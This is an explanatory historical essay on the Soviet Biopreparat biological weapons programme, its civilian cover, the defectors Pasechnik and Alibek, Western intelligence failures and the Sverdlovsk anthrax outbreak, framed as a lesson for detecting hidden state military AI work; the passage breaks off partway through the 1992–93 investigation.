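# The defectors Pasechnik and Alibek, the discovery of Biopreparat, and the detection of hidden military AI work

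## The treaty, the secret programme and the two defectors

Biopreparat was a Soviet organisation that officially served civilian medicine and industry but secretly did much of the work of the largest known biological weapons programme. Biological weapons use microbes, or poisons that living things produce, to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 giving up such weapons, but violated it from the day it took force in 1975 until the Soviet state collapsed in 1991.

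Western governments had suspected for years that the programme existed, but they learned its size and structure mostly from two men who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, and Ken Alibek left for the United States in 1992. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, Pasechnik revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. That figure is so round that it probably reflects how surprised people were rather than a precise comparison.

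### What the Convention bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germs in war, but states could still make and keep them. The Biological Weapons Convention restricted both. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* gives the full text. Under Article I, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins unless their kind and amount have a "justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them.

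Whether the Convention allows someone to hold a microbe depends on its type, its quantity and its purpose, according to a 2021 note for the United Nations by the law professor Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov. The Convention has no list of forbidden microbes. A flask of anthrax bacteria is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, in good part because of what the owner intends to do with it.

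The treaty does not ban research, although Britain, which first proposed the treaty, had wanted it to. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare policy, reprints the British draft of 10 July 1969, which forbade research "aimed at production" of the prohibited agents. The United States and the Soviet Union then settled the final wording between themselves and submitted identical texts on 5 August 1971. These left out the research clause, so a state could do a great deal of research and still claim that it had developed nothing.

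The other gap is verification. The British draft provided only for investigating complaints, not for routine inspections of laboratories. This corrects the usual account, found in Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), that the American and Soviet negotiators also deleted the draft's provisions for on-site verification. Under the draft, a state that believed someone had attacked it with germs could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay. A state that only suspected secret production had to complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto, and the Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked.

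The British government described the loss more narrowly. In a written answer of November 1971 in Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament, the minister Joseph Godber said the main difference from the British draft was that the new text lacked an express ban on use and a complaints procedure for alleged use. He did not list inspections among the losses, and it is hard to see how the dropped clauses would have opened any Biopreparat site to inspectors.

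The provisions that remained in the Biological Weapons Convention were even weaker. Parties promise to consult one another about problems, and they may take a complaint, with evidence, to the Security Council. France abstained when the General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none in December 1971, partly because its representative thought the international controls inadequate. Other treaties of the period had stronger means of verification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the American–Soviet agreements on strategic nuclear weapons relied on satellites and radar. Diplomats tried to negotiate a verification protocol for the Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The Convention now has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page of the UN's disarmament office.

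### Offence and defence in one laboratory

Offensive work aims to produce weapons, while defensive work, which the Convention allows, aims to protect against them with vaccines, treatments, detectors and ways of cleaning contaminated equipment. But defensive work also requires dangerous microbes, animals to test on and staff who understand how an attack would go. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists seven aims of Soviet defensive research, including assessing the damage that an enemy's biological weapons might do to the Soviet Union. Much the same calculation could be used to plan an attack on another country.

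Soviet scientists often did civilian and military work in the same institutes. The army's institute at Kirov developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock, and vets gave it to more than two million animals during the Second World War. By 1960 they were vaccinating 140 million a year. Anthrax killed 30,500 domestic animals in the Soviet Union in 1947 and 3,500 in 1960. From about 1953 the institute was also the lead agency for all Soviet research and development on biological warfare. The vaccine work was real, so a visitor who saw only that could have missed the military work.

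Biological work is dual-use, meaning that the same building, equipment and skills can serve both civilian and military purposes. Evidence such as a bomb designed to hold microbes, or production far beyond any medical need, can reveal an offensive programme, but early research involves neither. To learn the purpose of that research, an outsider needs the orders behind it or someone who has read them.

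### The decision of 1971

President Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969. At the end of 1971, by Leitenberg's dating, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of a weapons programme that had existed since 1928. Zilinskas more cautiously places the decision between 1969 and 1971. He also describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. (Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote a history of the programme together, so their accounts are not independent.) On either dating, the Soviet Union decided to expand the programme at about the time it was helping to write the treaty that would ban it.

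Zilinskas gives much of the responsibility for the secret programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin, and then Khrushchev, to suppress genetics, and the damage outlasted Lysenko's fall in 1964. Ovchinnikov wanted money for the new techniques of genetic engineering and thought he could get it through the armed forces. He is said to have remarked, "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that this may be apocryphal. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who ran the military side of the programme and faced opposition from officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

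Distrust of the Americans helped the case for the Soviet programme. Soviet security officers told weapons scientists that the United States was still doing offensive work in secret. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army encouraged that belief until mid-1971 by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a covert American programme continued. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision, and adds that it does not appear in the Central Committee papers that surfaced in 2006. Its absence from those papers is weak evidence because they begin in 1986, fifteen years after the decision, so the interviews are stronger evidence.

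The whole story of the decision rests on testimony, because Russia still keeps the documents of the time secret. Pasechnik described a memorandum that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee, but he had never read it; friends in the Academy of Sciences had told him the gist. Even managers in Biopreparat were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, and they could give Leitenberg and Zilinskas only educated guesses about how the armed forces meant to use the weapons.

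The expanded programme also drew on the ministries of Agriculture and Health, but three bodies matter most here:

- The 15th Directorate, a small group in the General Staff of the Ministry of Defence, directed the programme and ran its military laboratories.
- The Military Industrial Commission oversaw the development and procurement of every Soviet weapon, from building the factory to the finished article, as the University of Maryland (2013) sets out in a briefing on the programme.
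- Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973–74, ran some 45 nominally civilian institutes and plants and in fact answered to the 15th Directorate.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

In 1975 Pasechnik, a 38-year-old Leningrad scientist, was offered the chance to run the Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations, one of Biopreparat's main research centres. In his first interview, with Urban (1993) in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, he said that he defected because the work disgusted him, and that he learned only afterwards that it broke a treaty. That sounds convenient, but it could be true, because when *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the Convention had entered into force, it left out the articles that say what the Convention bans.

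Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, was an army colonel who had run one of the largest Soviet biological weapons plants. From 1988 he was first deputy director of Biopreparat. He had therefore seen the organisation from headquarters, whereas Pasechnik knew one institute thoroughly and its neighbours in part.

### From the decision to the Trilateral Statement

- **End of 1971:** The Central Committee approves the expansion.
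- **10 April 1972:** The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain sign the Convention.
- **1973–74:** The Soviet government sets up Biopreparat.
- **26 March 1975:** The Convention enters into force. The Soviet Union maintains that it has no biological weapons.
- **1979:** Anthrax escapes from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk.
- **November 1986:** The Politburo discusses destroying the weapons stockpile while keeping the rest of the programme.
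- **October 1989:** Pasechnik defects.
- **Spring 1990:** The United States and Britain deliver a joint démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, asking Moscow to end the programme.
- **1991:** Western experts make their first visits to Soviet sites.
- **April 1992:** Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, decrees the programme's end.
- **September 1992:** Russia, Britain and the United States sign the Trilateral Statement, which promises access to military sites. Alibek leaves for the United States that autumn.

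Accounts differ on two of these dates. Zilinskas puts Pasechnik's defection in March 1989, but Leitenberg puts it in late October, which fits Urban's "late in 1989". Leitenberg dates the démarche to mid-March 1990, while the University of Maryland briefing dates it to 15 May. May looks more likely, because Leitenberg's own count of as many as fifteen high-level Western approaches to Moscow starts in that month.

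### Insiders, instruments and the question

An insider is someone who works or has worked in a concealed programme and can report on it. A defector is an insider who flees to another state. The alternative to insiders is technical means, which gather information from instruments and records, such as satellite images, intercepted signals, power data and the tracking of computer chips. Technical means detect signatures, the observable traces an activity leaves, such as heat, new construction or unusual purchases.

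Technical means of verification suited the nuclear treaties because few other things look like a missile silo. They suited biological weapons less well, because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like an antibiotics factory. By 1989 Western agencies had been watching the Soviet Union with some of the most expensive instruments ever built, yet they had badly underestimated its biological weapons programme. Two defectors then revealed what years of outside observation had not. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, left in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, followed three years later.

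The question matters again because of hidden military AI work, meaning military development or use of artificial intelligence that a state conceals from a rival or from the other parties to an agreement. AI is dual-use, much as microbiology is. Software that finds damaged crops in satellite photographs is similar to software that finds tanks. The large physical difference is that training the most capable AI systems takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, and the buildings and power lines this requires are hard to hide. Instruments may therefore be better at locating AI sites than they were at locating Biopreparat's, but no better at showing what goes on inside. How far the Biopreparat case applies to AI depends on exactly why observers failed, starting with how Biopreparat made itself look ordinary.

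## How a weapons programme was hidden inside civilian biotechnology

Most of what an outsider could see of Biopreparat was genuine. Its institutes had civilian names, its factories sold real products, and the whole organisation officially belonged to a civilian ministry. Biopreparat kept secret who paid for it, who gave the orders and what most of the equipment was for.

The two most detailed accounts of the cover are Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999) and Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. *Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir, describes it from inside headquarters. Smithson draws on visits to 16 Soviet weapons sites and interviews with more than a hundred of the scientists, but takes much of the programme's structure from Alibek, so the two accounts are less independent than they seem.

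### Military money behind a civilian ministry

Biopreparat reported to the Ministry of Medical and Microbiological Industries. Its director, Yury Kalinin, was a deputy minister there and also a major general. According to Smithson, the 15th Directorate ran Biopreparat, funded it and supplied most of its staff. A general in a special department of the state planning committee handled Biopreparat's budget, while civilian officials handled the budgets of every other part of the economy.

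Estimates of the programme's cost are uncertain. Alibek recalls being authorised to spend the equivalent of $200 million in 1990, when the whole programme spent close to $1 billion on developing weapons. Smithson gives about $1 billion for an entire five-year plan that Gorbachev approved in 1987, though that plan may have covered only new weapons and new plants. Another estimate puts the cost of Biopreparat's first fifteen years at 1.5 billion roubles or more. Soviet officials set both the prices and the exchange rate, so none of these figures can be reliably converted into Western money.

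A civilian programme provided an innocent explanation for spending on the weapons programme. Zilinskas describes a 1974 edict that promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, issued three years after the secret edict that ordered the military work. An outsider who noticed the new institutes would have correctly concluded that the country was trying to catch up in biology.

The officers had to look like civilians as well. Alibek never wore his colonel's uniform at headquarters, and he carried two internal passports, one describing him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat and the other giving his military rank. When he reported for his first post in 1975, his new commander told him off for arriving in uniform. His letter of assignment gave only a post office box number, which the programme used in place of an address.

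The second passport, a payment from the defence ministry or a full list of Kalinin's titles could have exposed this part of the cover. Satellites could not have photographed this evidence, because it existed only in documents and in what people knew.

### Real products

Alibek's first post was at Omutninsk, a factory complex in a forest about 600 miles east of Moscow. It had made pesticides from microbes since the 1960s. More than ten thousand people lived and worked there. Trucks came and went every day, children played in one part of the compound, and the guards at the gate wore no uniforms. A concrete wall and an electric fence surrounded the working area, but Alibek thought an observer could have mistaken the place for any of the dozens of isolated factory towns in the Soviet Union. The production workers who trained him made pesticides and knew nothing about weapons.

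Other sites made human and animal medicines, some of them for export. Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad nominally developed vaccines and ways of protecting crops, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). He understood its real purpose only once his laboratory was running. By one estimate, civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any Biopreparat site. That was enough for a cover, because a large factory could still produce many goods with that share of its activity, and its customers could vouch for them.

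The civilian public health work was real, though it also served as cover. The anti-plague system was a network of laboratories that dated from the Russian Empire and responded to outbreaks of dangerous diseases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Growth of the Anti-Plague System during the Soviet Period* traces how it grew from a dozen facilities to more than a hundred and came to provide critical support for the weapons programme. A visitor would have expected to find plague bacteria in one of these laboratories, so their presence would not have revealed any weapons work.

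The programme's purchases looked civilian too. In 1976 Alibek helped unpack hundreds of boxes for a new laboratory at Berdsk in Siberia. They held American and Japanese fermenters (tanks for growing microbes), Czechoslovak reactors and French flasks. Most of the equipment, he says, came from the United States and Britain. Because the programme could use standard machines, suppliers had little reason to question the orders.

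The safety precautions were harder to explain. The programme had tens of thousands of square metres at its highest level of containment, in sealed areas where staff worked in protective suits. The United States had two facilities of that grade. A pesticide factory doesn't need such rooms, but an outsider had to get inside or see the drawings to know they existed.

### Factories in reserve

The Soviet programme relied partly on mobilisation capacity instead of stocks of germ weapons, which have to be guarded and may be found. Alibek described this capacity to subcommittees of the US Congress in 1999 (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*) as facilities that did other work in peacetime but could rapidly start making weapons if war was near.

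Before Biopreparat existed, the Soviet government was already planning civilian plants that could switch to making weapons in an emergency. Under Khrushchev, it began building one at Berdsk in 1957 and ordered another at Omutninsk in 1958. Biopreparat took over both in 1974.

In 1983 Alibek took charge of another reserve plant, at Stepnogorsk in northern Kazakhstan. It occupied more than half the buildings of Progress, a state enterprise that made pesticides and fertiliser. He was officially the deputy director of Progress, but also secretly the "war commander" of the whole installation. If Moscow sent a coded message, he was to switch the factory to weapons production and keep it running until Moscow told him to stop or an enemy destroyed it. Several thousand pesticide workers shared the compound, and nobody was allowed to tell them what the new part was for.

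Idle equipment is weak evidence of a violation, since a manager can always say that a large fermenter is needed for large pesticide orders. But the Soviet Union kept stocks as well as reserve plants. Alibek testified that it held hundreds of tons of anthrax, though his tonnages are among his more disputed claims. Smithson describes refrigerated bunkers and some sites that produced continuously.

An analyst could identify the bunkers at Stepnogorsk from above, but nothing on the outside of the other buildings showed that they held a weapons factory. The compound's high grey walls, electric fence, armed guards and belt of bare ground showed that it was important, but not why. Stepnogorsk itself was a uranium-mining town ten miles away, so an analyst who noticed the guards might well have thought of nuclear weapons first.

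The better evidence of a weapons programme was inside the plants, because a pesticide plant does not need machinery for filling bombs or a vault of anthrax bacteria. It does not need war drills either, and Alibek testified that the programme tested all its reserve plants for readiness.

### Closed towns and open ones

Smithson's description of scientists living in remote, closed cities that did not appear on maps fits only some of them. Pasechnik's institute was in Leningrad, and Biopreparat's headquarters was in Moscow, in the former home of the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff. A car with American diplomatic plates once stopped outside the headquarters. Several people got out, looked at the fence for a few moments and drove away, and the staff talked about it for days.

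The Ministry of Agriculture, which developed weapons against crops and livestock, put many of its plants in the middle of towns as camouflage. As a boy in Alma-Ata, then the capital of Kazakhstan, Alibek used to play in a rusting factory across the street from his home. Many years later he read in old reports that the factory had made such weapons until the early 1960s.

Pasechnik's institute was not allowed to handle highly dangerous microbes inside Leningrad, so it worked on equipment and processes. This probably improved its cover, since a visitor would have found no deadly microbes to ask about.

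Closing a town kept out neighbours and foreigners, but satellites could still photograph it. The pictures would have given little evidence of biological weapons work, because a secret site could also have belonged to the Soviet nuclear weapons industry, which had a larger network of secret cities and plants.

The programme controlled its staff's movements more tightly than it controlled its buildings. Only a few of the most trusted scientists could go abroad. Staff who spent the summer at the army's test site on an island in the Aral Sea could not tell their families where they were going or why. A foreign colleague might have noticed that a good microbiologist never came to conferences, but this would have been weak evidence of weapons work, because many Soviet scientists in harmless fields could not travel either.

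These limits depended on the judgement of whoever signed the permits. In 1989 Alibek approved a trip to France for Pasechnik, at the invitation of a French company. Pasechnik did not come back, becoming the first person to defect from Biopreparat in its fifteen years.

### Answers for visitors who had not yet come

Biopreparat's cover story became much more elaborate after 1986, when, by Alibek's account, the Americans began demanding entry to Soviet laboratories. In 1988 he took charge of preparing for inspections.

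A task force in Moscow received the equivalent of $400,000 to make the sites look civilian. To explain why they had so much sealed space, it drew up blueprints for an imaginary biodefence plant and government orders that demanded the highest level of protection. A special unit then pretended to supervise the building of such plants and hired dozens of civilians as its engineers. If a visitor objected that real Soviet vaccine laboratories had nothing like these sealed areas, his hosts would reply that those laboratories were decades old and that standards had risen since.

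Biopreparat also produced a manual for its employees in 1988. It gave them an answer to memorise for every question the managers could think of, such as what a room was for or why a machine was there.

Colonel Viktor Popov, who directed the institute that housed the task force, warned that only the most gullible visitor would believe that the giant fermenters and testing chambers were for pesticides. Alibek rejected his report but accepted that the most suspicious equipment would have to go into hidden storage.

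Smallpox was a bigger worry because a World Health Organization resolution allowed the Soviet Union to keep the virus only at one institute in Moscow, but Biopreparat was working on it at Vector, its virus research centre in Siberia. The managers considered moving the legal stock to Vector, which would have given them an excuse for having the virus there. The Ministry of Health, which controlled the stock, refused.

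Everyone who memorises a script like this learns that there is something to hide, and a single leaked copy is evidence of deception. Western experts, who began visiting in 1991, disbelieved much of what they heard.

### Four levels of clearance

The programme protected itself from its own staff through compartmentation, which means giving each worker only the part of a secret that the job requires. Smithson describes four levels:

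1. Newcomers took what looked like ordinary research jobs, for example studying how a virus causes disease. Nobody told them about weapons.
2. At the second level, officials told scientists that their research would serve only to defend the country against an aggressive American weapons programme.
3. At the third, scientists learned that the work was offensive and received an overview of some of the weapons projects.
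4. At the fourth, they learned about specific weapons and some of the connections between them.

Scientists signed a promise of secrecy at every level. Other descriptions of the system give three levels, with a single level, called F clearance, for everyone who knew the work was offensive. Of Vector's 4,200 staff, 30 had F clearance. Zilinskas says the programme was classified even higher than nuclear weapons, because international law was about to forbid it.

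Many scientists who were not cleared to know about the weapons work suspected it long before anyone confirmed it to them. New recruits thought it odd that they could not talk to colleagues in the next laboratory, and they noticed the unusual security at nearby buildings. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who helped to plan the research, remarked that only someone with milk still wet on his lips could fail to understand what the work was for. Confirmation could still be a shock, and one scientist in Smithson's account threw up within minutes of hearing it.

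Officials also told different people different things about the treaty. In 1975 Alibek signed forms that described his work as defensive. A KGB officer then told him, in a private five-minute conversation, that a treaty banned biological weapons, that the Soviet Union had signed it and that the Americans were cheating. Civilian scientists at Biopreparat say that nobody told them about the treaty. Both accounts could be true, since Alibek was an army officer and the military institutes did inform their staff.

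Very few people could have described the whole programme. Alibek knew all of Biopreparat, but he did not meet officers from the General Staff unit that put the weapons on bombers and missiles until 1988, after thirteen years in the programme. Smithson slightly overstates his knowledge by naming him as one of the top staff who could describe it all.

The government was compartmented too. By Alibek's account, only four senior Soviet leaders knew the full secret: Gorbachev, the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the Politburo member in charge of military industry. The foreign minister was not among them, so Soviet diplomats passed on denials that they had reason to doubt but could not check. Internal documents presented in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the leaders themselves later argued over the cover-up.

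### How the KGB controlled the staff

The KGB, the Soviet security service, enforced these rules with no more than about fifteen employees at each site, who relied on informers among the staff. The head of the counterintelligence unit automatically became a deputy director of the site but reported to KGB headquarters. In Biopreparat's Moscow office, a KGB department held the secret files and the only photocopier. An officer who brought Alibek a folder had to stay in the room while Alibek read it.

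The KGB gave managers and promising scientists as much attention as it gave junior staff. In 1978 Alibek sent Moscow an enthusiastic report on a weapon he had developed at Berdsk. He had forgotten a rule requiring him to tell the KGB about special projects, and his superior denied having ordered the work. The local KGB commander called him in and shouted at him for working on his own authority.

Leaving the programme was difficult. In his first year Alibek took a five-hour train journey to post a letter to his father, hoping the KGB would not intercept it so far from the base. He asked his father, a wounded war veteran, to write to the defence minister requesting a transfer for him. The minister replied warmly but refused. Smithson found that many scientists objected to the work but feared the consequences of leaving. They had no free press to talk to, and the Ministry of Justice had special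 courts for the programme's legal affairs. They also had good reasons to stay, including high pay and access to shops closed to ordinary citizens.

### Counting the programme

Estimates of the programme's size differ, partly because knowledge of it was so divided and partly because they count different things. Alibek testified that he was responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, figures that cover only Biopreparat. The employee count may well include people who only ever made pesticides or medicines. He said more than 60,000 people were involved "to varying degrees" in the whole programme, including the army and the other ministries.

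Smithson estimates that about 65,000 people worked for all the ministries together. Some 30,000 of them worked in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture, which leaves about 10,000 for the Ministry of Health, the Academy of Sciences and everyone else. She gives a total of 40 to 50 facilities, but the separate figures for each ministry add up to more than 70. Perhaps the lower total excludes institutes where weapons research was only a minor part of the work.

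A third estimate gives Biopreparat 52 sites. Some of these were workshops, garages or establishments that existed only as cover, which probably explains most of the difference from Alibek's 40. The same estimate gives at least 50,000 people for "the whole system" and another 15,000 in the military's own facilities. The 50,000 more likely covers every civilian body that took part than Biopreparat alone, for which Alibek gives 32,000. Subtracting the military's 15,000 from Smithson's 65,000 also gives 50,000.

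On that reading, the estimates agree fairly well, at about 30,000 people in Biopreparat and 60,000 to 65,000 in the whole programme. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Smithson cites Alibek for several of her numbers.

### Cameras and insiders

The features that hid the programme from cameras were mostly ordinary, such as industrial buildings, pesticide trucks, guards in plain clothes and reserve plants that looked like any other factory. They did much less to deceive the people who worked inside. Compartmentation, which did not help against cameras, limited what any one defector could reveal.

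The two kinds of protection sometimes conflicted. The walls and bare ground at Stepnogorsk kept people out but made the site easy to spot from above. Real pesticide production provided innocent activity for satellites to photograph, but it brought thousands of workers without clearance into the compound. The ban on talking to people in neighbouring laboratories kept projects separate, though it also made new recruits suspicious.

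Compartmentation also protected the programme's details better than its existence. When Pasechnik defected, Alibek and his colleagues took comfort in how much he did not know. He had not worked on weapons production, and much of what he could say about it would be hearsay. But he knew what Biopreparat was for. Some 40 institutes and factories shared that parent organisation and its civilian cover, so once he explained its purpose, all of them were suspect.

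## What Western intelligence knew before 1989, and what it missed

By 1986 the United States had publicly and correctly accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. American analysts knew about a military anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk, suspected there was a test site in the Aral Sea and had noticed the Soviet army's interest in genetic engineering. But they misidentified which part of the army ran the programme, and their public report of that year does not mention Biopreparat.

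### The public report of 1986

That report was *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Only eight of its pages describe the Soviet programme, and the rest are mostly treaty texts and an introduction to biotechnology. The agency wrote it to answer requests from Congress, the armed forces and the public, so it shows only what officials were willing to disclose, which was less than they knew.

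The analysts' main argument was that the Soviet effort was too large for any protective or peaceful purpose, and they had seen no reduction in it since the Convention took force in 1975. They admitted that medical research and weapons research were almost impossible to tell apart. They also noted that the Soviet government had made biotechnology a priority in 1974, and they believed the Ministry of Defence was using the new techniques to develop weapons. The civilian biotechnology drive was part of the programme's cover, so the analysts had partly seen through it.

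| Subject | Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive programme | It existed and broke the Convention | Correct |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax escaped from a military site | Correct about the source, wrong about the number of victims |
| Island in the Aral Sea | A "candidate" test site | The army's open-air test site |
| Genetic engineering | The military was using it to develop new weapons | Correct |
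| Control | The Ministry of Defence, with its Chemical Troops overseeing development, testing and storage | The ministry's 15th Directorate, partly through Biopreparat |
| Sites | Military plants, and research institutes with some military funding | Also Biopreparat's nominally civilian network |
| Types of weapon | Bacteria and toxins | Also viruses, including smallpox |
| Purpose | Use on the tactical battlefield | Also strategic attacks |

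The analysts were right to look to the Ministry of Defence for the people in charge, but they chose the part of it that was easiest to see, the Chemical Troops. It was a reasonable guess. The Chemical Troops had about 45,000 officers and soldiers in the ground forces alone, whose job was to keep the army fighting on contaminated ground, and more than 30,000 special vehicles, which satellites could photograph. The 15th Directorate, which was actually in charge, worked through a dozen or so military institutes that were much harder to recognise from above.

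Western analysts made a more serious mistake in emphasising battlefield use, which would have made the weapons a matter for generals. In 1989 Pasechnik surprised the governments that heard his report by saying that the programme was strategic, meaning that its weapons were for use against distant cities and were therefore a matter for national leaders.

The booklet was also out of date on production. The only weapons plant it names is Sverdlovsk, but the Soviet Union had stopped making anthrax there after the 1979 accident and had set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk as a replacement. The accident had drawn attention to Sverdlovsk and helped push production to Stepnogorsk, which was better hidden.

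### What the classified analysis added

American agencies had a better picture in secret. A year before the public booklet, several of them, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed on a CIA memorandum titled *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW [biological and chemical warfare] Agents* (1985). It describes a new kind of programme, separate from the traditional one. Classified research institutes across the country reportedly developed the microbes and kept them in small quantities. If ordered, they would send these "seed" cultures to selected factories that normally made civilian products. The analysts thought the factories could probably switch to making weapons in "days to weeks", so the Soviet Union would not need large stocks.

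This is very close to the mobilisation capacity that Alibek later described to Congress. The analysts also saw that a state organised in this way could limit itself to research and testing that might pass as defensive under the Convention, and still have enough material for weapons within months of starting production.

The word "reportedly" suggests that the description came from a person rather than a photograph. The name Biopreparat does not appear in the part of the memorandum that the CIA has released, but censors removed most of the pages, and it could have been in those. The analysts conceded that they could not firmly connect the tests they knew about to the new programme.

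Other American reports of the 1980s, which Smithson summarises, identified at least seven military facilities and recognised that an interagency council on molecular biology helped oversee the programme. Analysts reached some of these conclusions by reading published Soviet science. The CIA's memorandum used an open Soviet publication to show that Ovchinnikov headed a council coordinating biotechnology in more than 200 institutions. Ovchinnikov, who had argued for the weapons, was publicly known as a civilian science administrator.

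Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, said that these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they went beyond the evidence too often. He was right about the evidence, though several of the conclusions turned out to be correct.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Much of the suspicion in the 1980s came from an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 68 people in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The first news reached the West that October, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American papers on the case, which show how the analysts' views changed.

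On 15 October 1979 the CIA passed on an émigré's story that an accident at a biological warfare institute had killed 40 to 60 people, but it judged the evidence insufficient. Early in 1980 the Frankfurt newspaper added that there had been an explosion at a secret military installation, and that perhaps a thousand people had died. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and signs that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city.

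American instruments had therefore recorded the emergency as it happened. The pictures showed some kind of trouble at a military site, but analysts didn't understand what they were seeing until émigrés told them what to look for.

Smithson relates that in March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency set out further detail from four Soviet informants. The most useful was a physician who had talked to doctors treating the victims. According to the informants' accounts, people heard a loud bang at the military complex, and four days later seven or eight reservists who had been inside it died. On the tenth day an official told hospital doctors that contaminated meat was to blame. The authorities moved the patients to an emptied military hospital, ordered residents to be vaccinated and kept mourners away from the funerals. Workers bulldozed parts of the complex or covered them with new asphalt.

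American officials disagreed about how much this proved. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret paper of March 1980 that the department's historians later published, records both views. An interagency committee on weapons found a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active programme at the site. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production. By October 1981 the committee's specialists still thought it highly probable that the Soviet Union was keeping anthrax for weapons, but they now called an active programme at Sverdlovsk only "possible".

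The estimates of deaths became less accurate as reports accumulated. The émigré's figure of 40 to 60 was close to the truth. By the autumn of 1980 the US Air Force was citing 200 to 2,000. The 1986 booklet repeats reports of hundreds of deaths within ten days and possibly 1,000 or more cases in the following weeks. Many of these reports were second-hand, and several informants may have been repeating the same rumour.

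### The tainted-meat story

The Soviet government admitted the outbreak but blamed it on meat from infected animals. Anthrax was common in livestock around Sverdlovsk. In March 1980 the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the American suspicions as an attempt to stir up the arms race and discredit the Convention.

The cover story was a good one because parts of it were true. Animals had died, and vets had reported their deaths before doctors reported any human ones. A Soviet legal magazine described a woman who had broken the law by dumping an infected cow in a well.

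The timing of the deaths also seemed to support the meat story. People went on falling ill for about six weeks, but textbooks gave the incubation period of anthrax as five to seven days. A cloud of spores would have blown past in hours, so all its victims should have become ill at about the same time. Contaminated meat can stay in a refrigerator for weeks, so people could have eaten it and become ill at different times. American analysts tried to explain the later cases by suggesting that the cloud had also infected cattle, whose meat then infected people.

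Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, doubted this. The CIA brought him in to examine the evidence. He saw no sign of the intestinal form of the disease that bad meat should have caused in the later victims, which made him wonder how reliable the informants were. He also learned that an American physicist, Don Ellis, had been living in Sverdlovsk on an academic exchange during the outbreak. Ellis had driven his children to school every weekday and noticed nothing unusual.

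In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, an interview from many years later, Meselson says he had no strong belief either way and thought somebody had to go and look. But in April 1988 he arranged for Soviet health officials to present their case in three American cities, and he called their case "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

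The CIA remained unconvinced, partly because Soviet officials had to add so much to their story. Most of the known victims were men. The officials explained that the head of a household got the largest portion of meat, and that drinking had damaged men's stomachs and made them more vulnerable. In a May 1988 report, CIA analysts called this explanation a fabrication.

Some scientists objected that even if the spores had come from Compound 19, the laboratory might have been doing defensive research, which the Convention allows. This objection was harder to answer than the meat story, because proof of a leak would not refute it.

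In 1980 Meselson had read an article in a Soviet veterinary journal that contained an important clue, the names of some of the villages where animals had died. He located them and found that four lay in a straight line, which he thought a highway might explain.

### How the investigation settled it

Meselson asked repeatedly for permission to visit Sverdlovsk, but officials refused until the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In February 1992, as Russia's president, he told President Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a military site, and in May he said so publicly. This was strong evidence, but Yeltsin was relying on what the KGB had admitted to him, so an independent test still mattered.

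Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The results appeared as Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*. The investigation combined four kinds of evidence:

1. **Autopsies.** Local pathologists had kept slides of tissue from between the victims' lungs. These showed the damage typical of people who have inhaled anthrax.
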